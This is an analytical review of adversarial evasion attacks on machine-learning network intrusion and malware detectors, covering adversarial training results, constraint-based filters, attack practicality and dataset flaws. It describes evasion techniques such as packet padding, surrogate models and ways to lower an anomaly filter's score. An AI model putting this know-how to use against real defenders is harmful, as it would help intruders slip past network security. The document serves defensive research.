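The team compared the directions in which the attacks moved each example, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. PGD and FENCE moved botnet rows in nearly the same direction, with average similarities of 0.88 to 0.97. On malware, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39.

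On the Neris data, PGD and FENCE also made their largest change to the same column, the number of bytes sent on port 443, which web browsers use for encrypted pages. PGD changed every mutable column a little, including many that FENCE never touched. Apparently the extra changes did no harm, and the model learned from the shared one not to rely on that column.

AIMED, by contrast, always changed a set of 266 malware features, many of which describe the system functions that a program imports. It also moved its examples much further, on average 42 times the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless program, compared with 0.02 times for PGD. Training on such tiny changes therefore doesn't expose a model to rows like the ones AIMED produces.

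FENCE also moved Neris rows about four times as far as PGD did. The team treats this difference as small, which is reasonable in comparison with the malware figures. The result suggests that direction matters more than distance, at least up to a point.

The experiments on the three kinds of data also differ in ways unrelated to realism. The botnet detector was a neural network trained with new adversarial examples throughout. The malware detector was a random forest, retrained on a fixed set of examples generated by running PGD on a separate neural network. Perhaps PGD's examples would have helped a neural malware detector. But retraining the same forest on AIMED's examples worked well, so the retraining method can't fully explain why PGD's examples failed.

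The botnet result is also limited evidence about packets, since FENCE never sends any. Robust accuracy covers only botnet rows, so it would not show a rise in false alarms. The team checked normal performance with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a random botnet row above a random benign one. AUC hardly changed after training with PGD, but it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it might not reveal a rise in false alarms either. On Rbot, AUC was only 63.5% to begin with, not far above the 50% of random guessing.

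### Adversarial training on CTU-13

The experiments by Simonetto and colleagues provide a harder test. They trained five types of neural network on PGD examples and attacked them with CAA, the combined gradient and genetic attack that counts only valid rows as successes. Their later benchmark reports the precision of the same types of model, meaning the share of alarms that are correct. For the botnet data, the percentages before and after adversarial training were:

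| Model | Botnet rows detected | Detected under CAA | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 98.2 → 98.2 |
| RLN | 97.8 → 97.3 | 94.0 → 97.1 | 81.9 → 90.4 |
| VIME | 95.1 → 95.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
| STG | 95.3 → 95.1 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 98.2 → 99.2 |
| TabNet | 96.1 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 95.8 → 50.0 |

VIME is the clearest success, as its accuracy under attack more than doubled with no loss of detection or precision. RLN also became more robust and raised fewer false alarms. PGD ignores the relations between features, so it can produce invalid rows. These results therefore agree with the FENCE finding that training on invalid rows can protect a botnet detector against valid adversarial ones.

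The search was short, however, at 100 rounds. A longer one had broken RLN without adversarial training, so it might also lower VIME's 94.0%.

After adversarial training, TabNet detected 0.2% of botnet rows, or about one of the 407 in the test data. Its overall accuracy was still 99.3% because almost all the traffic is benign. Its AUC was 97.8%, so it still gave most botnet rows higher scores than benign ones. The training seems to have shifted the scores below the alarm threshold without destroying the model's ability to tell the two apart. A lower threshold might let it detect many of the botnet rows again, but the defender would then have to retest its robustness.

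On phishing sites, TabNet made the opposite mistake. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack from 11.0% to 91.8%, apparently the largest improvement on that dataset, but its precision fell to 62.6%. Because half the sites in the data are legitimate, that precision means it flagged about 59% of the legitimate sites as phishing. STG's accuracy under attack rose from 58.0% to 90.0%, but the share of legitimate sites it flagged also rose, from about 9% to 22%.

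The model matters as much as the kind of data. On consumer loans, the same training raised RLN's accuracy under attack from 0% to 63.0%, but VIME's only from 2.4% to 10.4%. Whether invalid examples expose the weakness that a valid attack uses therefore depends partly on what the model has learned.

### Adding synthetic rows

In their benchmark, Simonetto and colleagues also test whether more varied training data improve the defence. Each training batch contained as many synthetic rows as real ones. Five generative models produced some of the synthetic rows. A simpler method, Cutmix, produced others by combining half the features from one real row with half from another row of the same class.

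No method was best for every model and dataset. Cutmix combined with adversarial training most often gave the highest robustness, in 7 of 20 cases. In a flow record, Cutmix could combine one flow's packet count with another's total bytes and mean packet size, which would break the relation between the three values. Its success also suggests that training rows can be useful even when they describe impossible data.

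Adding synthetic data sometimes made adversarial training effective where training on PGD examples alone did little. On loans, synthetic data from a generator called TVAE raised VIME's accuracy under attack from 10.4% to 66.1%, while its precision fell only from 32.1% to 30.8%. On botnet traffic, synthetic rows from WGAN made VIME less robust under normal training, but combined with adversarial training they brought its accuracy under attack to 95.2%.

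Other combinations made the detector useless. With TVAE's rows, VIME labelled practically all traffic as botnet activity, even after adversarial training. The team compared the distributions of synthetic loan records from good and bad generators and found nothing that would have predicted such failures, so a defender has to test each combination on unaltered traffic.

In the benchmark, models that were more accurate on unaltered rows also tended to be more robust after adversarial training with synthetic data. On the loan data, the correlation between accuracy on unaltered rows and accuracy under attack rose from 0.15 to 0.76. Part of this rise could come from the scoring, because both accuracies cover only the attacked class, and a model that rejects most loans does well on both.

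### Altered attacks and new attacks

In November 2026, Zaro tested whether detectors that withstand altered versions of known attacks are also better prepared for new ones. The test used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and detectors without any special defence.

The attack could change only the 42 features that an attacker can influence. Because it works on a logarithmic scale, a budget of ε lets it multiply a large feature value by about

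exp(ε · σ)

where σ is the feature's standard deviation on that scale. With σ = 3.2 and ε = 0.2, this gives the typical factor of 1.9. But a quarter of the features can grow by a factor of more than 2.8, so one value of ε gives an attacker much more room in some columns than in others.

For the comparison, Zaro removed one family of attacks from the training data, retrained every detector and measured how much of the missing family it caught. The 1% limit on false alarms applied throughout. The table gives detection rates in percent. Its second column shows the lowest rate under any attack with ε up to 0.2:

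| Detector | Altered known attacks | New: denial of service | New: distributed denial of service | New: port scan | New: password guessing | Average of six new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 98.8 | 100 | 48.1 | 57.3 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 97.9 | 100 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 40.2 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 4.3 | 100 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 3.8 | 100 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 22.8 |

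Robustness to small changes poorly predicted how well a model detected new attacks. The random forest and XGBoost were equally robust, but the forest caught almost twice as many flows from new attack families. Both measures ranked the tree ensembles above the neural networks, though with only four models even that agreement could be due to chance. Robustness and detection of new attacks also differed on a second dataset, where the convolutional network detected 96.3% of altered attacks and 28.5% of new ones.

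This is probably because a padded port scan still resembles other port scans, while password guessing may look unlike anything in the training data. Every detector caught new distributed floods, presumably because ordinary floods remained in the training data.

Detection also depended heavily on chance. The random forest caught either more than 80% or about a quarter of the flows from an unfamiliar port scan, depending on which flows Zaro sampled for training.

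Zaro did not test adversarial training, so it might still improve detection of new attacks. But a high robustness score alone is not evidence that it does.

Two further checks in the same study bear on the value of invalid examples. The first applied Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search to a sample of flows. It proved that, for at least 99.8% of them, no permitted change at ε = 0.2 could hide the flow from the random forest. The result for XGBoost was similar. This is stronger evidence than a failed attack, which could have missed a change that works. Zaro suggests that the trees may rely on columns the attacker can't change, such as those for the server's replies.

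The second check enforced the eight identities between columns. Without it, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke an identity, depending on the attack and budget. Recomputing the dependent columns after every step made little difference to the query attack. At ε = 0.5, the convolutional network detected 20.7% of the altered flows with recomputation and 18.7% without it, while the FT-Transformer detected 65.6% with it and 66.7% without it. For this attack, the detection rate on invalid rows was a good estimate of the rate on consistent ones. The estimate would be less reliable for plain PGD on NSL-KDD, where Grini and colleagues' filter removed most of the effect.

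### Rejecting rows that break the rules

A defender could leave the classifier unchanged and flag rows that violate the domain constraints. Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) suggest that operators could use learned rules this way, and also treat a rise in violations as a sign that normal traffic has changed.

The main problem is false alarms. Of the 22,544 genuine NSL-KDD test records, 401 (1.8%) broke the learned rules. Some of those records are attacks, so flagging them is correct. But if benign flows break the rules equally often, a network with a million benign flows a day would get about 17,800 false alarms daily, or one every five seconds. Zaro's threshold, for comparison, allows 10,000 per million.

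Suppose an attacker adds 100 flows altered with PGD to those million. At the highest violation rate Sheatsley and colleagues measured, the filter would flag 82 of the altered flows, and about 1 alarm in 220 would be correct. Examples from their sparse attack broke the rules at most 10% of the time after 10 steps. At a 10% rate, about 1 alarm in 1,800 would be correct.

The team considered an attacker who knows the rules. Their repair program fixed nearly all the invalid examples from the sparse attack, and the repaired records would pass the filter.

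CAA is an even stricter test of this defence, because its scoring is equivalent to a filter that catches every violation and never flags genuine traffic. Under this scoring, TabNet without adversarial training still detected none of the altered botnet rows.

A perfect list of rules would be useless as a filter against attackers who send real packets, because real packets never break the true constraints. Learned rules can catch some of this traffic because they also exclude combinations that are possible but missing from the training data. They therefore work as a simple anomaly detector, and can raise false alarms on harmless traffic with such combinations.

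### Looking for traces of the attack

In July 2026, Bunzel and Siwakoti proposed two filters for detectors that use autoencoders. Both check for traces of PANDA, the attack that encodes 235 packets as an image and alters the bits that represent packet timing.

The first filter measures how much of the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls in the timing columns:

S = error in the timing columns / total error

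The filter flags a window of packets if S is at least 0.16. For cameras, the average S was about 0.04 without the attack and 0.32 with it. The filter caught all but 111 of 39,058 altered windows and wrongly flagged 2 of 39,058 unaltered ones. It did much worse on one smart light bulb, where it caught 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans.

The second filter is a small autoencoder that examines only the timing bits. It missed 19 of 1,342 altered windows and wrongly flagged 1 of 1,342 unaltered ones.

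These false-alarm rates may not apply to everyday traffic. There are as many altered windows as unaltered ones, and the unaltered ones include attacks such as ARP spoofing, in which a device impersonates another on the local network. Many of the unaltered windows may therefore be the original attack windows rather than benign traffic.

Neither filter was tested against a realistic evasion attempt. The first was tested on images that the attack had altered in memory but never converted to packets, so a simple check for bits other than 0 and 1 would find the same images. The second was tested on traffic that had been saved as packets, but saving it had already undone most of the evasion, so the original detector would probably have caught it anyway.

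Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker doesn't know about the filters, and they leave attackers who adapt to future work. Such an attacker could try to lower S by adding errors elsewhere. If the timing columns account for 32 units of error out of 100, adding 101 units in the other columns would reduce S from 0.32 to just under 0.16. But that would double the total error, which the original detector treats as a sign of an attack. Checking both S and the total error might therefore be harder to evade than checking either alone, but testing this would require an attack that targets both.

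## Evidence from deployed detectors and real attackers

In most experiments so far, researchers attacked a detector they had trained themselves on a public dataset. An intruder on a company's network starts with much less information. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that most published attacks are unrealistic because attackers lack the necessary knowledge, struggle to turn a perturbation into working packets, and may find that the detector has changed before they can use their results.

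elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed research published since 2022 and drew an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into everything the attacker would need. The table sets their judgements beside experiments that assume each kind of access:

| Access | How plausible for an outsider | Experiments that assume it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own packets | plausible | all packet-level attacks |
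| The list of features | a guess based on popular datasets | Han and colleagues' main test |
| The detector's output | very unlikely, since only administrators see it | You and colleagues |
| The training data | unlikely | most surrogate attacks |
| The feature vector itself | highly impractical | all attacks that edit rows |

Most research on evading a NIDS falls in the last row. elShehaby and Matrawy take that observation from *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2022 article in which Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues tried to specify the abilities and circumstances a practical attack requires.

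An intruder who controls the machine running the detector could give it any feature values, even impossible ones. But elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an intruder with that much access could find a working change by trial and error and would not need gradients, and they do not consider this a machine-learning problem.

### Three attacks that assume less

elShehaby and Matrawy found three published attacks that come close to being practical, and they see a catch in each.

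The simplest attack is blind padding, which Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi tested in 2024. An infected computer inside an organisation adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to its UDP packets and to some of its TCP packets, then recalculates the checksums to keep the packets valid. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector, but can't tell whether the padding helps. It would achieve nothing against the linear detector from the padding example, and if that detector's weight on bytes per second were slightly larger, it would make the flow look more malicious. elShehaby and Matrawy report that blind changes sometimes backfire this way.

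The second attack, by Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, relies on indirect signs of how the detector reacts. These signs also vary with network traffic and hardware, and the attacker must stay on the network for a long time to collect them, which increases the risk of discovery.

In the third, Debicha and colleagues (2023) train surrogate models on traffic recorded by infected machines, then change the duration, packet count and byte count of botnet traffic. However, the experiment gives the attacker half of the target's training data. Recording traffic on a few infected machines would provide neither that data nor its labels.

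### Retraining the detector every day

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether an attack still works after the detector has changed. They trained three models on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a successor to CIC-IDS2017: a fully connected neural network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine. They retrained each model daily on a random sample from all the days so far. The attacker had full access to the first day's model and could change every feature, but then used that day's gradients against the models of the next two days.

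The table gives the PGD results as percentages. The false-alarm rates follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that half the test rows are benign.

| Model and measure | No attack | Same-day gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network: attacks detected | 100 | 50.1 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| Fully connected network: false alarms | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
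| Convolutional network: attacks detected | 100 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Convolutional network: false alarms | 0.6 | 75 | 11 | 4 |
| Support vector machine: attacks detected | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Support vector machine: false alarms | 0.4 | 70 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three models recovered to at least 92.9% accuracy, although the training data contained no adversarial examples. Results for FGSM and for the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, were similar.

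Accuracy is a poor measure of evasion here because the attack altered benign rows too. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 58.4% on the first day, but it still detected 92% of the attacks. Most of its errors were false alarms on altered benign rows, and an intruder cannot control other people's traffic. The fully connected network gives the clearest evidence about evasion. Altering rows with day-old gradients made it miss about one attack row in ten, and using two-day-old gradients made it miss one in seven, so the second retraining did not help further.

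The support vector machine's complete recovery is odd, because FGSM moves each feature of a linear model according to the sign of its weight, and a model retrained on partly the same data would normally keep many of those signs. Perhaps the new day's traffic was very different. Traffic on a real network may change less from one day to the next, and old gradients would then stay useful to an attacker for longer.

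elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that attacking a constantly changing model becomes comparable to adding random noise. They did not include random noise in the experiment, so it does not test this. Nassiri and colleagues' comparison with noise would be a suitable model for such a test.

Retraining is also harder in practice than on a labelled dataset, because someone has to label each day's traffic. If the operator uses the detector's own labels, any malicious flow that evaded it enters the next day's training data as benign, and the model may learn to accept similar flows.

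Some attacks may not depend on the current model's gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy expect that retraining won't change how well blind padding works. Surrogate attacks already have to work on a model whose parameters the attacker has never seen, so daily updates may affect them less.

### What packet-level work answers

The packet-level experiments address part of this argument. elShehaby and Matrawy repeat a 2023 survey's criticism that existing attacks of this kind were never evaluated for whether the altered traffic remains malicious. This is too broad, because Han and colleagues checked this by replaying their traffic. The criticism applies to much of the other work, which relied on limits and rules instead.

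elShehaby and Matrawy also warn that altered header fields can cause the destination to discard a packet. But software can recalculate lengths and checksums, as it did in the blind-padding attack, and delaying a packet changes neither its header nor its contents.

Attackers also don't always need the detector's output to evade it. *NetGuise*, Han and colleagues' attack, and the attack that moves packets between time windows all ran without querying the target. Their results varied widely with the traffic and with how much the attacker knew, which fits elShehaby and Matrawy's point that success is hard to guarantee. But elShehaby and Matrawy also acknowledge that the three attacks they reviewed could be lethal against a NIDS.

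The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Most outsiders can't realistically edit rows of feature data or follow a deployed detector's gradients, but some attackers can probably hide some kinds of traffic without doing either.

### The search for attackers who compute gradients

At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) then looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they report finding no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

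They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning on images of web pages and passes pages to human analysts when their scores are near the decision boundary. In July 2022 there were about 9,000 such pages according to the researchers' slides, but 4,600 according to the guide to attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers identified 100 whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images to evade detection, techniques that attackers have known for decades.

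This case shows that simple tricks can cause problems for a commercial detector, but it is weaker evidence about sophisticated attacks because the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. An optimised page that received a confident "harmless" score would never have reached the analysts. The data also concern phishing pages, whose creators can change almost anything a visitor sees, whereas an intruder controls only part of a flow record.

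Another of the group's cases is Facebook's spam detection, which combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, including repeated queries to the system. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response depends on all the layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made a difference. Fooling one classifier would not be enough to get through, and the same would be true at a company that combines a flow classifier with known attack signatures and software on each computer.

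The third case is a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last. The number of queries is therefore an incomplete measure of effort, because it leaves out the time people spend on the attack.

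Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that actual attackers use simple tactics, and explain that attackers choose the working method that takes the least effort. An attacker who can succeed by cropping an image has no reason to train a surrogate model. If this explanation is right, the absence of optimised attacks doesn't show that detectors could withstand them. Attackers might start to use optimisation once the simple methods stop working.

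Attackers can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. Zaro's query attack on flow records works similarly. A person who adjusts a scan until it stops triggering alarms is doing a slow version of this search, even if nobody would call the result an adversarial example.

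### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Newer publications add little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) states that no concrete evidence shows a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and does not report a new search. elShehaby and Matrawy rely on the same work.

NIST's 2025 guide describes real attempts to evade face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, using methods such as masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In a later case, prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These attackers were trying to fool machine learning, but the guide doesn't describe any of them calculating gradients.

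In the guide's closest case for network traffic, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks evaded a deep-learning detector for command-and-control traffic, the messages between malware and its operators. Other researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a shadow model, another name for a surrogate, and using it to plan an attack on the real system. NIST says these demonstrations did not result in attacks in the wild. They do show that outsiders can learn enough about a commercial detector to evade it, which weakens the argument that attackers cannot get such knowledge.

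None of these publications documents a criminal or a state using optimised perturbations against a traffic classifier.

Attackers disguise their traffic in other ways. Parr (2026), in *When Malicious Traffic Looks Legitimate*, describes the use of proxies and trusted infrastructure. A proxy relays traffic, so the target sees the proxy's address instead of the attacker's. Malware can exchange messages with its operator through a well-known cloud service, so its connections go to an address that many employees also use.

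These methods mainly defeat checks on traffic's source or destination. Zaro removes addresses and ports from the data before training, so changing only the address would not affect those detectors. A proxy could still change a flow's timing, and a cloud service could impose its own packet sizes. The resulting record might look benign even if the attacker did not deliberately perturb it. The row-editing experiments cannot show whether this happens, which would depend on the service and the detector.

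### Why missing reports are weak evidence

A successful evasion produces no alarm, so the victim may never investigate it. If investigators later find the intrusion by other means, they can't tell from the flow records how the attacker chose the timing. A packet that arrives 0.03 seconds late looks the same whether an optimiser, a guess or a busy router caused the delay. Companies also have reasons not to publish how someone bypassed their security.

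The absence of public reports can be weak evidence that attackers do not optimise perturbations against traffic classifiers. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that they do, and a 20% chance that such attacks would have led to a public report by now, finding no report lowers the first estimate only to about 44%. If a report had been 90% likely, the estimate would fall to about 9%. Nobody knows the true chance of a report, but such attacks are hard to recognise, which suggests that it is low.

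Apruzzese and colleagues are similarly careful, despite their paper's title. They end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### How NIST classifies evasion

Official guidance recognises evasion as a type of attack even though field evidence is scarce. The 2025 edition of NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion takes place after deployment and is classed as an integrity violation because it makes the model produce outputs that serve the attacker. Black-box evasion has its own entry because it requires query access.

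The guide warns that adversarial examples in cybersecurity must respect constraints. It cites two sources, Sheatsley and colleagues and Chernikova and Oprea, for the finding that attacks from continuous domains don't carry over easily. It also calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces available to ordinary users. That reasoning applies better to an online service than to a NIDS, which has no such interface for outsiders.

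In November 2026, NIST published a draft of a new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which is open for comment until 18 December 2026. The draft again organises attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and lists evasion among its keywords. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks against agentic systems. These systems differ greatly from the flow classifiers discussed here.

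### Old traffic and faulty records

Without field data, most estimates of evasion come from public datasets, so their value depends on how closely those datasets resemble live networks.

NSL-KDD's traffic is 28 years old. Some of its features, such as the number of operations on access-control files, come from the payload, which a detector can't read when the connection is encrypted. The IRC service that appeared in so many of Sheatsley and colleagues' adversarial examples is also much less common today. Results on NSL-KDD can still show how an attack algorithm performs under constraints, but evasion rates measured on it are a poor guide to those on a current network. An earlier review by Martins and colleagues, which elShehaby and Matrawy summarise, found that some intrusion datasets are outdated and that most are similar to each other.

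CIC-IDS2017 is newer, but many of its published records are wrong. Zaro recounts that Engelen and colleagues found systematic errors in how the software constructed flows and how the creators labelled them. If the software ends a flow too early, the remaining packets become a second, shorter flow with misleading statistics. If a harmless flow is labelled malicious, a model that correctly classifies it as benign is scored as wrong, and a test of an attack on that model may count an evasion that never happened. Engelen and colleagues released corrected data, Liu and colleagues later released an improved version, and Lanvin and colleagues showed that the errors substantially change the reported detection rates.

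Correcting the errors doesn't remove every problem. Zaro started with 2.1 million flows from the improved version and removed 384,774 (18%), all but 28 of which were exact duplicates. When copies of a row appear in both the training and test data, a model can get the test copy right by memorising the training copy. After the cleaning, only 736 botnet flows and 104 web attacks remained, too few for firm conclusions about either.

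Similar rows from the same attack session can have the same effect as duplicates. To measure this, Zaro trained models on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested them on the latest 30%. The table compares this split with a random one, in percent. Altered attacks are those with ε up to 0.2:

| Model | Unaltered attacks detected, random → by time | Altered attacks detected, random → by time | False alarms, random → by time |
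|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 → 99.5 | 99.8 → 98.5 | 1.0 → 1.6 |
| XGBoost | 100 → 99.8 | 99.8 → 98.2 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 → 96.2 | 90.9 → 80.3 | 1.0 → 1.6 |

The convolutional network missed about twice as many altered attacks when they came from later traffic. A random split can therefore hide some of a model's vulnerability. The tree ensembles' results changed much less, but even the later traffic came from the same network and the same week as the training traffic.

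The newer CSE-CIC-IDS2018 also has errors in its features and labels. elShehaby and Matrawy found thousands of numbers stored as text and a few extreme values. The largest packet in the backward direction was near 6,000 bytes in four records out of millions, and at most about 1,500 in the rest. If an attack's budget ε allows a change of 1% of a feature's range, those four records raise the limit from about 15 bytes to 60.

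### How shortcuts distort the results

Even a dataset without errors can be too easy to classify. Suppose every attack in a dataset comes from one tool that sends 100-byte packets, while benign flows average more than 300 bytes per packet. A detector can then rely on packet size alone. If it flags any flow with a mean packet size below 200 bytes, it catches every attack and raises no false alarms, but an attacker who pads each packet by 101 bytes always evades it.

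On a live network, many harmless flows, such as DNS lookups, also consist of small packets. The detector would raise so many false alarms that the operator would have to replace it with one that combines several features. Neither 100% rate would apply to the replacement, and padding alone might not fool it.

The seven packet-length features that Nassiri and colleagues removed from CIC-IDS2017 were shortcuts. An attacker can change packet lengths, so a model that relies on them may be easy to evade.

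Other shortcuts make evasion look harder than it is. If a detector recognizes malicious traffic by something in the server's replies, an attack that can change only the client's packets will fail, and the detector will seem robust. On another network, where the servers reply differently, the same detector may have to rely on features the attacker controls. This may partly explain why Zaro's tree ensembles were so hard to evade.

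Tests across datasets can reveal both kinds of shortcut. Earlier studies that Zaro cites found large drops in detection when a NIDS was tested on traffic from another network. An attacker may therefore get past a detector trained elsewhere without altering any traffic. A test that alters only the attacks a detector already catches would not count those cases as evasions.
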